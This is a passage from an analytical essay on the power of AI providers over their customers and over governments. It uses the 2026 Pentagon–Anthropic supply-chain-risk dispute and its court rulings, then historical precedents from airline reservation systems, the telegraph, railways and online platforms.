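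On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" but that he had many other vendors, none of whom would ever hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop the department's partners from working with it, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later remarked that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger and the second treated it as essential to national security.

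Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as Hegseth's up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March. A day later, the Pentagon official who had written the case against Anthropic told Amodei in an email about a draft contract that "we are very close here".

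The ban was also a rough test of how quickly large organisations can drop an AI system. The government's personnel office blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models within about a week. The Pentagon gave its own offices 180 days. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, while trade associations warned that some of their members would have to re-engineer products they sold to the government. The civilian agencies' quick response shows how fast they could block a tool, which is easier than replacing it.

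### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in both California and Washington, D.C., because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. Lin suspended the measures in the California case on 26 March. On 8 April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military AI purchases during an active conflict.

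On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The law at issue lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier if "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system, and she found that Anthropic did not fit that description. She also found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it in public and had not given the company a fair hearing first. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

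She also examined what Anthropic could do to the military's systems. The Pentagon had warned in its original memo that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the military had deployed it, and could not see the military's prompts. A new model could reach the military only after the Pentagon and outside cloud companies had tested it. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing even the two restrictions in the contract.

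The Pentagon said in early September that Anthropic was still a designated risk, the Washington Examiner reported in *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. The designation under the second law was still in force, and on 25 September a D.C. Circuit panel upheld it by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

The second law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority read this to include training a model to refuse certain tasks, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the definition depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*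 (2026). They thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage" when needed.

By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude Gov after deployment. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The majority also cited occasions when Claude had refused government requests. One known case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial model. Lin had found no sign that the agency was unhappy with how Anthropic fixed the problem.

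The two courts could reach different results on the word "adversary" without contradicting each other, because only the first law contains it. Their disagreement about motive is harder to reconcile. Lin concluded that the government acted because of Anthropic's public criticism, while the majority in Washington concluded that it acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term. The majority pointed out that the Pentagon had tolerated the company's advocacy for years. Lin drew the opposite conclusion from the same history, because the Pentagon had also tolerated the two restrictions for years.

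Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting in Washington, argued that "manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive acts, as the words around it do. Otherwise, she argued, a contractor would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labeled a security threat. The National Law Review's analysis goes further and suggests that a software company could now count as a risk merely because it can send customers updates or cut off those who do not pay. The court did not have to decide that, but nearly every AI provider can do both.

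Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). In the meantime, the ruling keeps Claude out of Pentagon work but not out of other government work.

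### Who had power over whom

On one reading, a private company constrained a state. For two years, Anthropic barred the US military from using Claude for two purposes that the military considered lawful. The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, argues that a supplier's ability to withhold, alter or set conditions on critical technology is a risk even if the supplier intends no sabotage (*AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* summarises its brief). This resembles the republican view that a kindly master is still a master. The argument deserves some weight whatever one thinks of Anthropic's two limits, because another provider might use the same leverage for worse ends, and voters cannot remove either company's chief executive.

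But the Pentagon was never subordinate to Anthropic. It had other suppliers, six months to switch, and Anthropic's offer to help with the move. It also had three protections that few customers get and the brokerage lacks: its copy of Claude could not change overnight, it tested each new model before use, and Anthropic could not read its prompts.

On the other reading, a state punished a provider for refusing a contract. The Pentagon could have bought its AI elsewhere, but it also threatened Anthropic's business with other companies. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and the company feared losing billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. Lin's injunction prevented much of the damage, and the majority in Washington noted that Anthropic's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion. A smaller provider might have given in before any court could rule, which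 would let a government change what an assistant does for all its users by threatening the company behind it.

Each reading describes part of what happened. Anthropic had power over what its product could do, and the government had more power over whether Anthropic could sell it. Contractors that relied on Claude had little power over either. They must now keep Claude out of work they do under Pentagon contracts that include the ban. The National Law Review says it is unclear whether this extends to back-office tools such as accounting software. If the brokerage arranged home loans for soldiers under such a contract, it might decide it was safest to drop Claude altogether, even though Anthropic was willing to keep serving it.

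## Airline reservation systems as a precedent

In 1976, travel agents in the United States began choosing flights with computer systems owned by airlines. These owners sold flights themselves, whereas the brokerage's AI provider does not sell mortgages. Airlines, regulators and courts argued for decades about how far the systems distorted the agents' choices, and their records show in some detail what the owners did and what they gained.

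### Terminals on agents' desks

American Airlines and IBM built SABRE to keep track of American's own seats. Before SABRE, booking a round trip could take three hours and twelve people, according to *Distribution at American Airlines (A)* (Edelman, 2009). In 1976 American began supplying SABRE terminals to travel agencies, and 130 locations had them within a year. American reported that the first 200 installations brought in $20.1 million a year in extra passenger revenue, a 500% return on its investment. United offered agents a system called Apollo, and TWA, Delta and Eastern followed with their own.

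According to Fisher and Neels's *Estimating the Effects of Display Bias in Computer Reservation Systems* (1990), an airline industry committee was discussing building a shared system until United and American, which had the best internal systems, pulled out to develop their own.

After Congress deregulated air travel in 1978, airlines could set their own fares and routes. Passengers had many more options to compare, so they turned to travel agents for help, and by 1989 agents were booking more than 80% of tickets. Most agencies used only one reservation system, because each system had its own commands and adding a second would have meant more training and more complicated accounts. Agents therefore wanted a system that could book any airline, and the airlines that owned the systems added their rivals' flights. American, for example, now controlled a list that included both its own flights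 and its competitors'.

### Pushing a rival down the screen

The systems ranked flights partly by features passengers cared about. They usually listed nonstop flights above one-stop flights, direct flights above connections, and departures near the requested time above others. Rezendes (1988), in *Competition in the Airline Computerized Reservation System Industry*, explained this order to Congress on behalf of its audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO).

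An owner could also add a rule that favoured its own flights, a practice called display bias. The federal appeals court ruling *United Air Lines, Inc. v. C.A.B.* (Seventh Circuit, 1985) gives a hypothetical example. A customer wants to fly from Denver to New York at about noon. Frontier has a nonstop flight at 12:00 and United has an otherwise identical one at 12:25, so a neutral ranking would put Frontier's first. But if United's system adds a 30-minute penalty to competitors' flights, it ranks Frontier's as though it left at 12:30, below United's.

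The screen still showed the true departure times, so an alert agent would know that Frontier's flight was closer to noon. But many customers did not care about a 25-minute difference. The screen also had room for only eight flights, so a few such penalties could push a convenient flight onto the next screen, which the agent had to press a button to see. The court remarked that the advantage would seem small but was apparently big enough to earn the owners millions of dollars.

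In the early 1980s, some airlines that owned reservation systems made "co-host" deals with airlines that were strong in cities where the owners had few flights (GAO, *Airline Ticketing*, 2003). The co-host promoted the system to local travel agencies. In return, it paid lower fees and its flights appeared more prominently on the screen.

### Agents had a choice and airlines did not

By 1988 American and United dominated the business nationally, and each system was strongest where its owner had a hub. Rezendes gave these market shares:

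| System | Main owner | United States | Owner's hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| SABRE | American | 43% | 91% (Dallas) |
| Apollo | United | 32% | 76% (Denver) |
| PARS | TWA and Northwest | 10% | 77% (St. Louis) |

The owners competed for agents and charged them less than the service cost to provide, but leaving early was expensive. Contracts normally ran for five years. SABRE's required an agency to keep its bookings on the system at or above 75% of their level in an initial base period, and Apollo's required 50%. An agency that left early owed most or all of its remaining subscription fees, plus the booking fees that the owner had expected to collect from airlines. Some owners reportedly pressed agents to renew years before their contracts expired, which started a new five-year term.

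In 1986, 1,107 of 24,693 agencies (4.5%) switched systems. If contracts had expired evenly over five years, about 4,900 agencies could have left that year without a penalty, more than four times the number that switched. Some of those that stayed were probably content, since the terminals were cheap and useful.

Airlines had a worse problem than travel agencies. An agency needed only one system, but an airline had to be in all five, because each was the main electronic route to the agencies that used it. The systems therefore didn't have to compete for airlines as they did for agents.

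Continental tested this in 1984 by refusing to pay booking fees to PARS, one of the smaller systems. It gave in after six weeks because it believed it was losing too much revenue.

A hypothetical example shows why even a small system could win such a dispute. Suppose an airline earns $60 million a year through agencies that use PARS, at $100 for each flight segment (one leg of a journey). At $1.85 a segment, the most common booking fee in 1986, it would pay $1.11 million for those 600,000 segments. If it refused to pay and the agencies booked only 5% fewer of its flights as a result, it would lose $3 million in sales and save little by flying emptier planes. It would therefore pay the fee, and would probably pay twice as much.

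The Department of Transportation found that SABRE and Apollo charged about double what a booking cost them, even after allowing for a reasonable profit. Several airlines told GAO that no airline could survive without owning part of a reservation system. Southwest managed without one and did not pay full booking fees, but Rezendes thought Southwest could do this only because it offered cheap flights on routes that no other airline served.

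### What the owners gained

The owners also sold more tickets through agencies that used their systems. The Transportation Department collected the owners' own estimates and made a separate one, which Rezendes reported to Congress:

| Estimate | Before the 1984 ban on display bias | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Owners' analyses | 9–24% | 9–15% |
| Transportation Department | – | 12–40% |

The percentages are increases in an airline's revenue over what it would have earned without owning a system. By the owners' figures, an airline that would have earned $1 billion without a system would have earned $1.09 billion to $1.24 billion with one before the ban, and $1.09 billion to $1.15 billion after it. The department's range is higher than even the owners' range for the period before the ban, so the two sets of estimates must rest on different methods, and the table is not evidence that the ban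 increased the gain.

The result also depends on what would have replaced the owner's system. A 1983 analysis for United found that the airline earned 13% more from an agency that used its Apollo system than from one that used another airline's. GAO's *Airline Competition* (1986) reports that United later attributed only about half of this to extra sales, and the rest to business it would have lost if the agency had taken a competitor's terminals. Owning a biased system was therefore valuable partly because it kept agencies from using a competitor's biased system.

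The effect of the ranking itself is hard to isolate, because the first flight on a screen gets more bookings partly by being the best one for the customer. GAO recommended studying individual agents who used different systems. Suppose agencies in one city booked 40% of their passengers on United if they had Apollo and 30% if they had SABRE. Both groups could choose from the same flights, but agencies that already liked United might have picked Apollo, so the 10-point gap could overstate the system's influence. If the gap fell to 7 points when the ban took effect and nothing else changed, the 3-point fall would be a better estimate of the effect of display bias.

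Fisher and Neels estimated the effects of display bias before the ban, in work for Continental's antitrust suit against American and United. Later academic research supports the broader claim that airlines benefited from owning the systems. Duliba, Kauffman and Lucas (1996), in *Methodological Issues in the Assessment Market Share Effects of Airline Computer Reservations*, summarise their finding that placing terminals with agencies raised airlines' market shares at nine hubs and on 72 routes. But the researchers knew of only a couple of empirical studies, and the Transportation Department was still not collecting data on individual agents' bookings in 1992. The owners gained from their systems, but it is uncertain how much they gained and how much of that came from ranking.

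### The halo effect

Some of the extra revenue remained after 1984, which suggests that biased screens were not its only source. The Transportation Department attributed the remainder to a "halo effect", the goodwill that comes from "ongoing, mutually supportive business relationships" between an airline and the agents who use its system. An agent who has used SABRE for years, and whose sales representative at American sorts out her problems, may try American first without thinking about it.

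GAO also listed explanations less favorable to the airlines that owned the systems. These owners could see which travel agencies were booking with competitors and target their marketing accordingly. They could enter competitors' fares and schedules incorrectly, and some airlines alleged that the screens were still biased.

By 1992 regulators agreed that bias in the order of flights had virtually gone, and attention had moved to how the systems worked, according to GAO's *Computer Reservation Systems* (1992). If a travel agent forgot to specify an airline for certain functions, the system defaulted to the airline that owned it. The agent could see exactly how many seats the owner had left on a flight, but for other airlines the main screen generally showed only whether seats were available. Seat assignments came through at once on the owner's flights but could take minutes or hours on other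 airlines. The Transportation Department believed that this "architectural bias" was a main source of the owners' remaining gains. American and United replied that it hardly affected bookings and that they were removing it anyway. The vendors of the two smallest systems considered it a serious advantage, but they had an interest in saying so, and no one had usable data on how often the connections failed.

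The explanations call for different remedies. A regulator can order a system's owner to remove a default setting, but cannot easily stop travel agents from favoring a company because they like the help it gives them when they call. Airlines also paid agencies extra commission for exceeding sales targets, so some of the agents' apparent loyalty to the reservation system they used may have been a response to those payments.

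### The 1984 rules and the ways round them

The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated airlines, began investigating in 1982 after travel agents and other airlines complained to Congress. Its rules, which took effect in November 1984, prohibited the reservation systems' owners from using an airline's identity to rank flights on the main display and required them to charge every airline the same fee for the same service. The rules also limited agents' contracts to five years, and owners could no longer forbid agents to use a second system.

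The Board acted because it concluded that neither agents nor their customers could prevent biased displays or make up for them. United challenged the rules in court and lost. The Seventh Circuit held that the Board could prohibit practices that tend to deceive people without having to prove that they had deceived anyone.

Some of the rules had awkward side effects. When American and United introduced uniform fees, they set them so high that some airlines paid several times as much as before, though others paid less. The rules capped contracts at five years, and five years became the standard length.

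Owners also favoured themselves without breaking the rules. The ban covered only the main display, so some systems offered agents a second, biased one. The Transportation Department, which had taken over from the Board, persuaded the owners to stop this and then prohibited it in 1992.

Ranking criteria that did not mention any airline were harder to deal with. The Department of Transportation's *Fair Displays of Airline Services in Computer Reservations Systems (CRSs)* (1997) discusses how Apollo's rankings relied heavily on how close a flight's departure time was to the one a traveller requested. Suppose a traveller asks to leave at 9:00. One trip leaves at 9:05 and takes seven hours, with a change of planes. Another leaves at 10:00 and takes five hours, with one stop but no change of planes. Apollo could list the first trip higher, although many travellers would prefer the second. This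 helped United, which sent many passengers through hubs where they changed planes, and hurt Alaska Airlines, which had no such hub network.

American had also asked the department to make competing systems give less weight to total travel time. Its internal documents showed that ranking flights by travel time tended to push American's own flights down the list.

In 1997 the department required every display either to give significant weight to total travel time or to rank single-plane flights above connections. It postponed a decision on a broader rule requiring all ranking criteria to reflect what consumers want. In its earlier review it had doubted that there was a single best way to rank flights, and it did not want to second-guess every formula.

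The process was also slow. The original rules were due to expire in December 1990, but the department did not finish revising them until September 1992.

### Why the rules ended in 2004

By the time the department reviewed the rules again, the airlines had sold the systems. American's parent company began to separate from Sabre in 1996, United's system became a public company in 1997, and American, Delta and Northwest sold Worldspan, the last system under US airline ownership, in June 2003. The main justification for the rules had always been that airlines controlled the systems.

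Passengers had also found other ways to book. GAO found that the share of tickets bought online rose from 7% to 30% between 1999 and 2002. Some of these sales still passed through a reservation system, but those on airlines' own websites did not. Airlines kept their cheapest fares for their websites and used access to those fares to negotiate lower booking fees. Sabre, for example, cut its fees by 10% for airlines that let it sell all their published fares.

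Agents had also won better terms. The share of agencies with five-year contracts fell from 85% in 1998 to 47% in 2002, according to the Department of Transportation's *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations*. That document ended most of the rules on 31 January 2004 but kept the ban on display bias for another six months. The department thought the systems might otherwise start biasing their screens at once, and it remained concerned that independent owners could sell favourable placement to airlines. It kept its general power to act against deceptive practices.

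After airlines sold the reservation systems, the new owners had no flights of their own to favour, but they still had power over airlines. Rezendes had warned in 1988 that independent owners could charge just as much, and might charge more, because they would not profit from selling tickets. The fee per segment rose from a usual $1.85 in 1986 to an average of $4.25 by 2002, much faster than inflation, though the service also improved. Edelman reports that American, which had created SABRE, paid reservation systems more than $424 million in fees for 2001.

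Private contracts now provide some of the protection that the rules once did. Large airlines have clauses that require Sabre to display their flights neutrally, and in 2021 American sued Sabre under one of them, alleging that a new display favoured Delta. Cranky Flier's *American Sues Sabre to Stop Being Biased and Sloppy* describes an example that showed Delta's seats with extra legroom but left out American's. Delta sold such a seat as a separate fare, while American sold an ordinary ticket and charged extra for the upgrade, so the omission may have been careless rather than deliberate. American also objected that agencies would earn more for booking certain products, which it said would favour Delta. Sabre replied that American could have had the same deal (Skift, 2021). A small airline with less bargaining power might not get a neutrality clause.

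### What carries over to AI

Much of the case has a close counterpart in AI advice:

| Reservation systems | AI advice |
|---|---|
| American sold flights and ranked them | A provider may sell ads or its own products and also recommend what to buy |
| Eight flights fitted on the first screen | An answer may name three lenders out of forty |
| Agencies got cheap terminals, and airlines paid the fees | Users get free chatbots, and advertisers pay |
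| Contracts tied agencies to one system | Stored memory and tested prompts tie firms to one assistant |
| Owners kept an advantage after the ban on biased ranking | Users' trust may keep influencing them even if a provider ranks options neutrally |

AI providers usually have a less direct stake in what they recommend. American Airlines owned Sabre and gained whenever a travel agent used it to book an American flight, whereas most chatbot providers do not own a mortgage lender to which they could steer users. They are more like an independent Sabre that could sell placement, or like the system owners who made co-host deals, in which other airlines paid for better placement.

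The airlines' experience also weakens the argument that competition between AI providers would be enough protection. Travel agents could choose among five reservation systems, and this competition got them cheap terminals. It did not help Continental, because agents who used PARS could easily book Continental's flights only through PARS. Similarly, if most borrowers ask just one chatbot for advice, a lender will need to appear in every popular chatbot, however hard the providers compete for borrowers. The first businesses to become subordinate to AI providers may therefore be those that want chatbots to recommend them, and their customers may notice only that prices have gone up.

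But regulators could inspect a flight list much more easily than they can a chatbot conversation. An investigator could type the same request into Apollo and SABRE, print both screens and compare them with the published schedules. She could also judge the rankings by departure times and numbers of stops, although people disagreed about how to weigh them. A chatbot's answers differ from user to user, so a tester would need a great many of them to find a bias that an airline could have spotted on one screen. Unlike a list of flights, a chatbot can also argue for an option, as the persuasive ones did in the e-book experiment.

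Travel agents were also intermediaries, much like the brokerage, which uses an AI system to choose loans for other people. The couple will pay for a bad mortgage themselves, so they have more reason to check the advice than an agent whose customer left 25 minutes later than necessary. But an agent used the same screen every working day and could learn that it kept listing Frontier's flights too low, while the couple may choose a mortgage only once or twice in their lives.

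## Telegraphs, railways and online platforms

Telegraphs, railways and online platforms all made businesses dependent on a company that stood between them and their customers, and the owners took advantage of that dependence. An American newspaper of the 1870s that lost access to the telegraph had no quick way to get news from another city, whereas a travel agent whose screen favored certain flights could still find the others lower down. Electricity also made its customers dependent, but the companies that supplied it gained little say over how people used it.

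### One telegraph company and one news agency

Western Union took over its last two large competitors in 1866, which gave it more than 90% of the American telegraph market, according to Nonnenmacher's *History of the U.S. Telegraph Industry*. Few people sent telegrams, but nearly all newspaper readers saw news that had come by telegraph. Most of it came from the Associated Press (AP), a coalition of regional press associations. *Rehearsal for Media Regulation* (Blondheim, 2004) describes AP and Western Union as the first two private national monopolies in the United States.

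The Associated Press (AP) and Western Union made a deal soon after the Civil War (Lasar, 2011). AP got exclusive access to Western Union's wires and promised never to "encourage or support any opposition or competing Telegraph Company". Newspapers that took AP's news agreed to use no other agency, and a new paper could join only with the support of existing members in its region. This protected established papers from local competitors and ruined some newcomers. When Henry George, later a famous economist, tried to start a paper in San Francisco, AP refused to supply him. He set up his own news service in Philadelphia, and Western Union cut him off.

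The deal also shielded Western Union from criticism, since a newspaper that attacked AP in public risked losing its membership. Senate investigators complained in 1874 that Western Union had bound AP to oppose rival telegraph companies, and that it then cited the newspapers' silence as proof that nobody wanted a change. AI providers could gain a similar advantage if voters relied on chatbots to explain a bill to regulate chatbots.

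By Nonnenmacher's figures, the average price of a Western Union telegram fell from $1.09 in 1867 to 30 cents in 1900, while traffic grew from 5.8 million messages a year to 63.2 million. The company kept 30 to 40 cents of every dollar as profit, so a 30-cent telegram cost it roughly 20 cents. The service got cheaper almost every year, but the company could still put a newspaper out of business. Falling prices for AI would therefore be weak evidence that users are safe from providers.

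### The election of 1876

The Republican Rutherford Hayes won the presidential election of November 1876 by a single electoral vote, but a dispute over the results in several states lasted until March 1877. His Democratic opponent, Samuel Tilden, won the popular vote by about 250,000. Tim Wu's *The Master Switch* (2010), a popular history of communications monopolies, gives the best-known account of the telegraph's role. Wu suggests that Hayes might never have become president if Western Union had not secretly given his campaign access to his rivals' telegrams.

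Historians have documented that AP's coverage favoured Hayes. According to a summary by the historian Cameron Blevins, Blondheim's *News Over the Wires* (1994) describes the coverage as extremely biased, at a time when AP was cultivating a reputation for objectivity. Tilden's supporters called the agency the "Hayessociated Press". Whether the coverage changed many votes is unknown.

The claim about telegrams is harder to check. Wu and Lasar both write that Western Union passed Democrats' messages to Hayes's side during the dispute, despite its promise to keep all messages "strictly private and confidential". Lasar says the messages went through AP's general agent, a close friend of Hayes. Congress later obtained telegrams from the company, but Democrats never got to review them. Lasar quotes the historian Paul Starr, who writes that the telegrams went back to Western Union after two months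 and were destroyed, except for some that discredited Tilden.

One well-documented leak of telegrams came too late to affect the result of the 1876 US presidential election. In the summer of 1878, the New-York Tribune had nearly 400 messages between Democratic leaders and their agents in the disputed states, about half of them in cipher, according to The Columbus Journal's *The Cipher Dispatches* (1879). Telegrams from Western Union's files showed that Democrats had tried to bribe the officials counting the votes, according to American Heritage.

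A story about election night is the least convincing part. History News Network's *Communications Companies Have Been Spying on You Since the 19th Century*, which cites Wu, says that Western Union leaked a telegram to the New York Times to stop Hayes from conceding. The telegram supposedly revealed that the Democrats were not yet sure of victory. But HarpWeek, a history site based on the magazine *Harper's Weekly*, has a simpler explanation that requires no leak. Democratic leaders themselves asked the Times for its count of Tilden's electoral votes, and the paper's managing editor, John Reid, concluded that they must be unsure of winning. Hoogenboom's *Disputed Election* adds that the paper had received encouraging reports from four states.

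Hayes won by one electoral vote, so almost anything that helped him could have been decisive. The officials who threw out Democratic votes in the South are at least as plausible an explanation for his win as the telegraph, and Wu himself calls Western Union's network just one factor. Even so, Western Union carried both parties' messages while openly allied with the Republicans, and the Democrats had no comparable network to use. A chatbot provider holds more revealing material than Western Union did, because people often tell a chatbot what they are considering before they have decided.

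In 1881 the financier Jay Gould gained control of Western Union, and people stopped trusting it to keep their messages secret. Lasar notes that nobody ever proved Gould read his competitors' telegrams. On the republican view of domination, his customers had a problem even if he never read their telegrams, because he could have read them whenever he liked.

### Seventy bills and a telephone

Reformers tried for decades to break Western Union's hold, usually by proposing that the Post Office run a telegraph service. *Constructing an Industrial Divide* (Hochfelder, 2002) reports that they introduced over seventy such bills between 1866 and 1890 and that Congress passed none of them.

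Western Union's lobbyists blocked nearly every attempt at federal regulation, Nonnenmacher writes, and the states could do little about messages that crossed their borders. The newspapers that might have campaigned for reform depended on AP. The Populist Party campaigned for reform but collapsed after the 1896 election.

Opponents of nationalisation also had a reasonable argument. Britain had nationalised its telegraphs in 1870, and Hochfelder's *A Comparison of the Postal Telegraph Movement in Great Britain and the United States* (2000) finds that the service was cheap and easy to use, but soon ran a large deficit and held back the telephone. Congress did not clearly make American telegraph companies common carriers, which must serve all customers on fair terms, until 1910. By then Western Union had dominated the industry for 44 years.

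The telephone weakened Western Union more than Congress did. Gardiner Hubbard, the lawyer who led the campaign for a public telegraph, had financed experiments that he hoped would undermine the company's patents, according to Revolutions in Communication's *Three monopolies that built the telegraph*. Those experiments led to Alexander Graham Bell's telephone, and Hubbard became the first president of Bell's company.

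Hochfelder found conflicting evidence about the popular story that Western Union foolishly turned down a chance to buy Bell's patent for $100,000. Hubbard's letters suggest that he negotiated with the company for about a year from October 1876, but its own letterbooks contain no record of talks before February 1878. Western Union started its own telephone business, then agreed in 1879 to leave telephones to Bell. Bell was supposed to leave telegraphs to Western Union in return, but its long-distance lines gradually took over the telegraph's business.

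The telephone took decades to overtake the telegraph. A three-minute call from New York to Chicago cost $5.45 in 1902, when a short telegram cost well under a dollar, and the two did not cost the same until about 1960. The number of telegrams peaked only in 1945. AT&T, the company that overtook Western Union, was also a monopolist. It controlled Western Union from 1909 until 1913, when the threat of an antitrust case made it give up control. Users who wait for a better technology to free them from a provider may wait for decades and then become dependent on the new technology's provider.

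### Farmers with one railway

Many farmers in the American Midwest could reach only one railway with a loaded wagon. That railway could charge them what it liked, decide how many freight cars to send to their station, and give secret discounts to bigger shippers. Grain also had to pass through elevators, tall warehouses that stored it until it was loaded onto a train or ship. In Chicago, nine firms controlled all fourteen of the large elevators and agreed on their prices every year.

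Farmers were angriest that a short journey could cost more than a long one. In a case that reached the Supreme Court, the Wabash railway charged $39 to carry 26,000 pounds of freight from Peoria, Illinois, to New York. On the same day, it charged $65 to carry the same weight from Gilman, which was 86 miles closer to New York.

Illinois, Iowa, Minnesota and Wisconsin responded in the early 1870s with the Granger laws, named after a farmers' organisation called the Grange. The laws capped charges for transport or storage, and some banned charging more for a shorter journey than for a longer one. Small-town merchants also supported the laws, because they paid the high rates as well.

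In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), a Chicago grain elevator firm argued that the state's cap on storage charges took its property without due process. The Supreme Court ruled against the firm, holding that people who devote their property to a use in which the public has an interest must accept public control over it. Chief Justice Morrison Waite wrote that the elevators stood at the gateway of commerce and took a toll from everyone who passed. The Court upheld caps on railway fares and freight rates the same day. By then, however, the railways had lobbied against the laws, and several legislatures had repealed or weakened theirs.

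In *Wabash, St. Louis & Pacific Railway Co. v. Illinois* (1886), the US Supreme Court took away much of the states' remaining power to regulate railway rates. It ruled that a state could not regulate the price of a journey that continued into other states, even for the part inside its own borders. Farmers mostly complained about the rates for grain going to other states, and only Congress could now regulate those rates.

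### Why the shorter journey cost more

The railways had a better defence of their prices than farmers usually admitted. Loading and unloading a car costs the same whether it travels 50 miles or 500, so a short trip should cost more per mile. Competition, rather than loading costs, explains why Gilman paid more in *total* than Peoria. Several railways served Peoria, and the Wabash would have lost its customers there if it had charged them $65.

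Suppose it costs the railway $30 to haul one more carload to New York, and $53,000 a year to maintain the line, however many trains run. Peoria sends 2,000 carloads a year at $39, which leaves $18,000 towards the line. Gilman sends 1,000 carloads at $65, which leaves $35,000. Together they just cover the $53,000. Gilman can benefit from these unequal prices even though it pays more. If a law required equal prices, the railway might give up Peoria's business, and Gilman would then have to pay $83 a carload to keep the line open.

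But if the line costs only $40,000 to maintain, the railway could charge Gilman $52 and still break even. The other $13 is a profit it can make only because Gilman has no alternative. The farmers see a price of $65 in both cases, so they cannot tell which case applies without seeing the company's accounts. An AI provider's customers have a similar problem when its system advises them differently from their neighbors, since the difference may reflect their circumstances or the provider's interests.

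### A commission that kept losing

In 1887, Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act, which required railways to publish their rates, banned secret discounts, and required all charges to be "reasonable and just". It also prohibited charging more for a shorter journey than for a longer one on the same line in the same direction, if the circumstances were substantially similar. The act created the Interstate Commerce Commission to enforce these rules.

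The Supreme Court soon removed most of the commission's power. In 1897 it ruled that the commission could declare a rate unreasonable but could not set a new one. A railway that lost a case could therefore cut its rate slightly and wait for the next complaint. In another case that year, *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Alabama Midland Railway*, the Court ruled that competition at the more distant town could make the circumstances dissimilar. Since competition was the usual reason for such prices, this exempted most of them. Justice John Marshall Harlan objected that the decision went far to make the commission "a useless body, for all practical purposes". The railways won fifteen of the first sixteen rate cases that the Court heard under the act.

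In 1906 Congress gave the commission power to set maximum rates. A 1910 law removed the phrase about similar circumstances and made telegraph companies common carriers. Effective regulation of railway rates thus arrived about 35 years after the first Granger laws, and shippers got a real alternative only when lorries and paved roads spread.

The 1887 act did some good despite this weak start. Published rates let shippers and rival towns compare what they paid, which had often been impossible before, and later reformers could point to specific gaps in the commission's powers. But a federal commission could not lower rates until about 35 years after the first state railway laws.

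### Sellers on someone else's platform

Online platforms such as Amazon, Apple's App Store and YouTube help small businesses find customers they could not have reached alone. In *Platform-Dependent Entrepreneurs*, Cutolo and Kenney (2021) use Emerson's theory to explain why relying on a platform leaves these businesses so weak. The platform controls access to customers, which is what sellers need most. Buyers and sellers each go where there are many of the other, so a market tends to collect on one or two platforms, leaving sellers with few or no alternatives. Cutolo and Kenney report that Apple and Google together had 97% of the market for phone operating systems outside China.

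Sellers also become more dependent the longer they stay. A shop with four thousand good reviews on Amazon cannot take them to eBay. Platforms also stop sellers from building direct relationships with customers, for example by hiding buyers' email addresses. If YouTube blocks a video maker, she has no way to tell her followers where she has gone.

Platforms' contracts let them change the terms whenever they like, whereas a firm that supplies a supermarket usually has a contract with fixed terms. Platforms can also influence a seller's decisions without forbidding anything. Amazon paid self-published authors 70% of an e-book's price if it was between $2.99 and $9.99, and 35% otherwise. An author who charged $9.99 earned $6.99 a copy, and would have had to charge about $20 to earn as much at the 35% rate. Authors could still set any price, but most had good reason to stay within the range Amazon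 preferred.

Platforms can also compete with their own sellers. A former Amazon employee quoted by Cutolo and Kenney said the company could look up the sales history of every folder on its site, find the most popular colours and prices, and make its own folders. In 2018, Amazon removed independent sellers of Apple products as part of a deal to sell Apple's goods directly.

Cutolo and Kenney took many of their examples from news reports, which tend to cover sellers with complaints. They did not measure how often platforms use their power or whether sellers lose more than they gain. In *Leveraging Workforce Flexibility to Navigate Platform-Induced Uncertainty*, Cirillo, Cutolo and colleagues (2025) used a later survey of 20,638 Italian hotels and restaurants, about a third of which found customers through platforms. Those businesses had a roughly 5% higher share of workers on temporary, part-time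 or other non-standard contracts than similar businesses that did not use platforms. The difference was larger among businesses more exposed to a platform's decisions. Businesses on platforms may hire this way because a platform could suddenly cut their bookings, though businesses with unpredictable trade might also be keener to join platforms.

Many sellers resist by listing their goods on several platforms or setting up their own websites, and platforms try to stop them. YouTube, for example, closed the accounts of some video makers who used their videos to promote their streams on a rival service, Twitch. Sellers have occasionally succeeded by acting together. In November 2018 AbeBooks, a bookselling site that Amazon owns, banned booksellers in several countries. Hundreds of others took down their listings in protest, and AbeBooks gave in. These booksellers knew one another's trade and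 had other places to sell. YouTube's video makers had neither advantage when some of them formed a union in 2019, and Google refused to negotiate with it about pay.

### What Google and Apple put first

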